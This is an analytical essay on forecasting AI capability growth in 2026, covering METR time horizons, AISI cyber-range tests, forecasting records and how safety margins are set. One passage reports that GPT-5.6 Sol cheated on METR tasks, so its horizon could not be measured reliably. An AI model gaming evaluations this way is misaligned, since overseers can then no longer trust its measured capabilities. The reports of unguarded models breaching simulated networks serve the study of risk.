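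Costa also found that 73% of the measurements in the audit came from METR's programme. Even if dozens of articles cite the same acceleration, they are not dozens of independent observations.

METR's November update found no break in the exponential trend, with a doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Measurement gets harder as systems improve faster because researchers have less time to write tasks that are hard enough for them.

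### One step or a faster trend

A second kind of record combines many tests into a single index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

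Reasoning models seem to have brought both a one-off jump in AI capabilities and a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them, and the best fit for those three used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The 1987 superconductor had much the same effect on the record for superconducting temperature. Other accelerating curves also fitted the AI data well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

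The argument started again with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether AI was now speeding up its own development, but thought this probably wasn't enough to explain Mythos. Anthropic's researchers said Mythos made them four times as productive, compared with two times for Opus 4.6. Todd doubted the gains were that large, because METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

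#### METR's study of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

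The study included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could support a case for a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this case fails once the unreleased models are included. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

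A rough calculation shows how later models can help distinguish a single step from a lasting change in growth rate. Suppose Mythos brought eight months of progress in two, and progress otherwise continued at the old rate. The year from October 2025 would then contain 18 months of progress, making progress appear 1.5 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's interval. This makes a single step less likely but does not rule it out, because the two figures come from different indexes. A second year would separate the explanations further. After a single step, the average would fall to 1.25 times the old rate (30 months of progress in 24), while a lasting change in growth rate would keep it near 2.

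Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several reasons METR gave for being cautious about the result. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of the work, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

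The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Its researchers attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty, and thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Todd's doubts about the spring could therefore still be right. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

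#### What the public does not see

When a company trains several models but releases only the last one, its steady progress looks like a sudden jump to everyone else. If a company stops releasing its best models, public results level off even though its private progress continues, and a no-change forecast based on those results looks very accurate until the next release.

A later version of a model can be more capable than an earlier one with the same name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. The first completed a network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

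In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. Only six tasks in its test took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could hardly show how far above the trends the model was.

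### From never to always

In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, called Zero Energy. It had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the outcomes:

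| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, but no login credentials. The network had no human defenders, and AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards. These conditions limit how far the result applies to attacks on real companies, but they do not change the fact that one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded.

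A smooth rise in ability can produce such a switch when a test requires many steps in a row. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ.

The average number of steps it completes is p + p² + … + pⁿ. The earlier network, The Last Ones, had 32 steps, and researchers published both the average number completed and the number of full successes. AISI reports an average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. By the summer, the most capable US models averaged 28.5, according to the American standards agency NIST. The last three columns show what the formula implies for each average.

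| | Average steps out of 32 | Implied success per step | Implied full completions, 32 steps | Implied full completions, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 21% | 1% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 9% |
| Leading US models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 50% |

The success rate at a single step rises by only four percentage points from the top row to the bottom, but the rate of full completion nearly quadruples on the 32-step test and goes from about 1% to 50% on a 100-step test. Actual results changed more abruptly than the formula implies. Opus 4.6 never completed the network, and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, both below the implied rates. The later steps were probably harder than the early ones, which would keep full completions rare until a model could handle the hardest step, and then make them increase suddenly.

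Repeating a test also exaggerates the contrast. Twelve runs on one network present the same obstacles each time, so a model that can reliably get past the hardest one will probably succeed every time, and a model that can't get past it will fail every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about Zero Energy, because a success rate below about 78% would rarely produce them, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. But they are only one observation of how AI performs on hardened networks in general.

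Graded tests of the same models show a smaller but still large rise. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI security risks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several groups of challenges. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy group, from 15% to 30% on the medium group and from 17% to 39% on the hard group. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group. In a separate set of longer scenarios, the average rose from 27% to 59%. The older model could already do some of this work, so the switch on Zero Energy combined a real and unusually large improvement with a threshold in the test.

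Pass-or-fail tests also hide progress on either side of the threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the newer model's median cost was about 60% lower. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. A chart of that result would show six equal failures, and the first model to pass would look like a jump even if earlier models had come close.

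#### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about language models several years earlier. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it, larger models had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

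Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, progress on arithmetic looked smooth. They also showed that using more test questions could reveal that small models did slightly better than chance where a short test had shown only failure.

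In 2024, however, researchers at Tsinghua University reported that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general prediction error fell below a certain point, even when scores gave partial credit. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether an ability appears abruptly, using a graded score and enough test questions to detect slight improvement.

A threshold in the score can also correspond to a threshold in the world. Nine correct digits out of ten are useless to a bank that needs a correct total, and a company whose network almost withstood an attack has still lost its data. In these cases the all-or-nothing result is what matters, just as an aid agency cares whether hunger has crossed the level at which people start to die. The graded score is useful because it rises before the all-or-nothing result does. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had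 completed The Last Ones, but Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through it. A forecaster who looked only at full completions would have seen only zeros, which a no-change forecast would have fitted perfectly.

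## How to forecast AI capabilities when a jump is possible

Many AI predictions have now passed their target dates, and most of them underestimated progress. Forecasters who extended a trend often predicted too little progress too, because the trend steepened after they fitted it.

### The record of dated forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by 169 experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and four of those asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold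 standard in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. So the low AI forecasts did not come from general pessimism about technology.

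Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat either a no-change rule or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that moved slowly. The result is therefore little evidence about forecasts of AI test scores, for which a no-change forecast would have been even lower than the superforecasters'.

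Later forecasts had the same problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored personal predictions alongside those of experts, superforecasters and company leaders. The table also includes a survey from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and a trend forecast from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

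| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
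| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Task length without written reasoning | Trend: 7 minutes by 2028, 30 by the end of the decade | Probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |

The forecasts in the third row closely match an outdated trend. When the survey opened in April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. By the end of December, it would have reached about 3.4 hours at the original seven-month doubling time, or about 6.4 hours at a four-month doubling time. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours. The median expert also expected AI to take until 2030 to reach eight hours. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, even a seven-month doubling time would bring it to eight hours by February 2027.

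The last row shows a trend line that failed within months. It used data from 2019 to April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has probably already reached the level it projected for the end of the decade. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks in the test. The plausible range is 8 minutes to an hour, and even the bottom of that range is above the forecast for 2028.

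Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or national output by now.

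#### Forecasts of faster research

Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz recounts that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team did not expect a substantial one. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold pace at Anthropic and attributed 80% of the increase to AI, which implies that AI alone brought a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Greenblatt's error may therefore be smaller than METR's estimates imply.

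Forecasters have repeatedly brought forward the date by which they expect human-level AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that between two surveys a year apart, the median date experts gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters respond too slowly to news, as economists do before recessions.

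### Better test scores and ordinary work

A forecaster can underestimate AI's test scores and still overestimate what it will do in an office. Naam argues this from data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

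METR had expected a gap, because it times people with general skills, and someone who knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Its tasks are also tidier than real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* adds that METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 on its 16-point messiness scale, with none above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

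The forecast depends on whether the gap is constant or growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at a four-month doubling time, ability at ordinary work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. If ability at ordinary work doubles only every eight months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take more than three years, and the gap would keep widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. That is a short record, and staff may give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as ability rose.

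METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Applying a forecast for checkable tasks to tasks like these requires a separate argument.

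### Competing projections from the same record

Forecasters have drawn very different curves through much the same results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score and found that the best score had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They converted a score C into a time horizon with the formula

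time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

Each unit multiplies the horizon by about 40, so a gain of 0.55 units per year multiplies it by 7.6 per year, doubling it about every four months. The projection assumes this rate continues.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a plateau just as well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its midpoint fell in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best horizon at that time was between o1's 40 minutes and GPT-5's three hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of no more than about six hours.

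The first two rows of the next table start from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025.

| Projection | Assumption | Implied 50% horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend | Doubling every seven months | 11 hours |
| Ho and colleagues | Doubling about every four months | 27 hours (18 to 44) |
| Ge and colleagues, single S-curve | Growth slows after June 2025 | At most about 6 hours |
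| Measured, GPT-6 Astra | – | About a working week, or 40 hours |

Forecasts that assumed a constant growth rate did best, but only when the estimate of that rate gave enough weight to recent years. The comparison is rough because METR added longer tasks to its test in the meantime.

#### Successive S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the ability to reason at length:

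horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r),

where b and r each follow an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their importance. When one technology levels off, the other may be rising fastest, so their product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues proved that this also holds for a longer chain of S-curves, and that growth ends after the last one. A smooth past therefore does not guarantee a smooth future, because each new technology has to arrive in time.

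The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the predicted horizon, which is the product of the two curves, could rise at most fourfold after June 2026. It would probably not rise much more than twofold, because the basic models' curve was already well past its midpoint. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November, it would pass the fourfold limit in early 2027, and the fitted model would be wrong. A third technology could explain the continued growth, but the February model did not include one.

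Ge and colleagues did not present either curve as a firm forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their single S-curve fitted the past much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, but it did not produce a better forecast. Mean squared error gives most weight to errors on the latest and longest horizons, while METR fitted proportional errors across the whole record.

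*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a milder slowdown. Growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

#### Accelerating growth

An accelerating projection assumes that each doubling takes less time than the one before, for instance because AI speeds up research. Suppose a 12-hour horizon first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time. After one year the horizon is 125 hours, compared with 96 if every doubling takes four months. A forecaster could hardly tell the two curves apart from a year of data, but after two years the accelerating projection gives about 5,000 hours, compared with 768. Its doubling times add up to 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, at which point the formula gives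 an infinite horizon, so it must fail before then.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a reason why measured horizons might start growing faster even if the underlying pace of progress stays the same. People usually divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks. A system that can reliably do those pieces and keep track of them might manage the whole project. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a large project is itself difficult.

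*AI 2027* assumed strong acceleration. According to Naam, it forecast that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, well beyond what METR measured. The assumption could still prove right later, because accelerating growth curves differ most from constant ones near the end.

### A forecast with three paths

A forecaster who cannot choose between growth rates can give each one a probability. In a hypothetical example, the best system starts with a 12-hour horizon, and the forecast is for one year later.

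| Doubling time | Probability | Doublings in a year | Horizon after a year | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 60% | 3 | 96 hours | 57.6 |
| Two months | 25% | 6 | 768 hours | 192 |
| Twelve months | 15% | 1 | 24 hours | 3.6 |

The median forecast is 96 hours, the same as the four-month trend gives on its own. The mean is about 253 hours, and the fast path accounts for three quarters of it. The chance of passing 300 hours is 25%, compared with zero under the four-month trend alone.

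Each path also needs some spread. If the outcome typically differs from its path by a factor of two in either direction, the chance of passing 300 hours becomes 26%. With the same spread, the single trend gives 5%. Widening the interval around one trend helps, but much less than treating the growth rate as uncertain.

A fourth path would be a one-off eightfold jump on top of the four-month doubling trend. Like two-month doubling, it would end the year at 768 hours. By the end of the following year, it would reach about 6,100 hours, while two-month doubling would reach about 49,000.

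#### Choosing the scale

Adding percentage points is a poor way to forecast a test score. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 43% for September 2026. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1:9 to 1:3 over the same period, and extending them at the same growth rate gives 56%. The actual score was 94%, so both forecasts were far too low, though the second was closer.

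Part of the remaining gap may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer key can lower a good model's score, and correcting the key then looks like an improvement in the model.

The average of the three paths also depends on the scale. Averaging the hours gives 253 hours, while averaging the number of doublings gives 3.45 doublings, or 131 hours. Both are valid, so a forecaster who reports an "average" has to specify which one.

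#### The error bars of the measure

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so three doublings from a starting point in that range lead to between 40 and 528 hours. The four-month path passes 300 hours if the true starting horizon is above 37.5 hours.

Cheating by the model can widen the range much further. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 if cheating counted as success.

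Forecasters who want to project from computing power, which drives much of the progress, have little data to work with. Costa found only seven systems with both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Developers of closed models rarely disclose training compute, and none of the open-weight models in the audit had a METR horizon.

#### Internal and public models

A forecast has to state whether it covers all models or only public ones. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the unreleased models in METR's Anthropic study were better than any public model. On the central path, with a doubling every four months, public models pass 300 hours after about 19 months. If the developer's internal models are four months ahead, they pass it after about 15. The same four-month lead is larger on the fast path, where it amounts to two doublings instead of one.

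#### From a general score to a particular task

Ho and colleagues' capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, which still leaves room for large errors on individual models. If models' horizons typically lie a factor of eight above or below the average, a horizon estimated from the score would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.2. Models also have particular strengths. Several Claude models did better on a coding test than their general score predicted, and worse on a test that used images.

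The required success rate matters just as much. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success, which is far too unreliable for most jobs. That rate may be enough for an attacker, because if attempts are independent and failures do the attacker little harm, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. It is also easy to check whether a break-in worked, so hacking resembles the tasks on which AI improves fastest. The same general score can therefore exaggerate what AI will do for an accountant while being a fair guide to what it will do for a hacker.

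### Updating after a surprise

A surprising result is direct evidence about the current level of capability. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because a single high result could also reflect a one-time jump or a measurement error. Forecasters can reasonably revise their estimate of the level at once and their estimate of the growth rate more slowly.

Suppose the forecaster expects the four-month trend, which gives 34 hours at month 6, but the reading is 96 hours, 1.5 doublings above the forecast. The next table compares four responses. The third moves the growth rate a quarter of the way towards the rate implied by the surprise.

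| Response | Forecast for month 12 | If it was a one-off step (actual 272) | If growth is faster for good (actual 768) | If the reading was wrong (actual 96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old forecast | 96 | 2.8 times too low | 8 times too low | Correct |
| Move the level only | 272 | Correct | 2.8 times too low | 2.8 times too high |
| Move the level and a quarter of the rate | 352 | 1.3 times too high | 2.2 times too low | 3.7 times too high |
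| Move the level and the whole rate | 768 | 2.8 times too high | Correct | 8 times too high |

The rule does well after a one-off step, but it fails when growth has permanently sped up or when the reading is wrong. A second reading two months later does not reliably distinguish a one-off step from faster growth. By then, a one-off step leads to 136 hours and faster growth to 192, a difference well inside METR's recent error bars. By month 12, the difference is nearly threefold.

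#### When growth really has sped up

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The forecast started from about five hours and assumed a little under two doublings a year. In February, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. Updating only the starting point to 12 hours, and keeping a six-month doubling time, would have given about 38 hours for December. GPT-6 Astra had already reached about 40 hours by September. At the pace METR found in November, the horizon would be around 80 hours at the end of the year, so Cotra's revision looks a little high but much better than the 38-hour forecast.

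Todd's forecasts from early 2025 failed in the same way. It was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those figures were too low.

#### When the reading is wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the opposite danger. A forecaster who accepted the 270-hour figure in June 2026 and extended it at a four-month doubling time would have expected over 400 hours by September, about ten times GPT-6 Astra's horizon. "At once" should therefore apply only to a precise measurement. With both quantities in doublings, the best adjustment under normal errors is

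new level = forecast + k × (reading − forecast), with k = F / (F + M),

where F is the variance of the forecast's error and M the variance of the measurement's. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, which implies a standard error of about 0.95. If the forecast has a typical error of one doubling, k is 0.53, so the forecaster should move about half of the way. In the example, the level rises from 34 hours to about 59 instead of 96.

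### Trusting the trend or planning for a jump

Extrapolating smooth trends has a good record on broad measures of AI capability. A forecast using the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2025 came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual horizon a year later, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament could not beat simple extrapolation. Combining many tests also evens out jumps in individual skills. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which looked like a leap on METR's chart, was not far from the trend on Epoch AI's broader index. The main projections of a plateau or slowdown have so far been less accurate than the exponential trend.

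People responsible for safety still have reasons to plan for jumps. Dangerous abilities are specific, and specific abilities have jumped before. Performance on tasks without written reasoning jumped with GPT-6 Astra, and the ability to attack a hardened network jumped in the British tests. The trend has also steepened, with the doubling time falling from seven months to 3.6 months. If progress comes from a chain of technologies, they may not arrive at even intervals.

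The 96-hour median in the three-path forecast is a sensible basis for most budgets and staffing plans. A decision about a safety limit at 300 hours depends on the 25% chance of the fast path. By the cost-loss rule, that chance justifies any precaution that costs less than a quarter of the harm it would avoid.

### How often to test, and how wide a margin to leave

Suppose a developer decides that a 300-hour horizon would be dangerous without new safeguards. A model that passes today's test can improve until the next test, and then for as long as the safeguards take to install. If the total wait is w months and the doubling time is D, the developer has to act once the measured horizon reaches

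300 / 2^(w/D).

| Total wait | Act at, with a four-month doubling | Act at, with a two-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 212 hours | 150 hours |
| 4 months | 150 hours | 75 hours |
| 6 months | 106 hours | 37.5 hours |
| 12 months | 37.5 hours | 4.7 hours |

Annual testing is of little use if AI advances quickly. Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend monitoring that can detect sudden jumps, and specific triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Bengio and colleagues, who write an international report on AI safety, found a single annual edition too slow and published an update after nine months. Outside testers cannot always make up for infrequent testing, because METR warns that it skips some model releases and may measure others some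 time after they come out.

Measurement error requires a further margin. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. With a four-month wait and a two-month doubling time, dividing the 75-hour action level by 5.5 lowers it to about 14 hours. Allowing for a one-off fourfold step as well lowers it to 3.4 hours, which the best models passed long ago. A developer who wants this much protection has to install the safeguards now, regardless of the next test result.

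More accurate tests can therefore be more useful than more frequent ones. Reducing the error factor from 5.5 to 2 multiplies the action level by 2.75. Cutting the wait from four months to two multiplies it by only 1.4 on the central path and by 2 on the fast one. Frequent testing also cannot catch a jump that happens within a single training run. To catch one, the developer has to test each new model before its own staff start using it, since internal use may already carry the risk.

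The threshold for precautions may be in the wrong place. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked a possible substantial acceleration in research before full automation. Anthropic also plans to make its models harder to steal and its own AI development easier to monitor by the time two years of progress happen in one. In August it said that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's range for October was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the best available measurement could not show whether Anthropic had reached double the old pace. Precautions that start at 1.3 times would have applied across the whole range.
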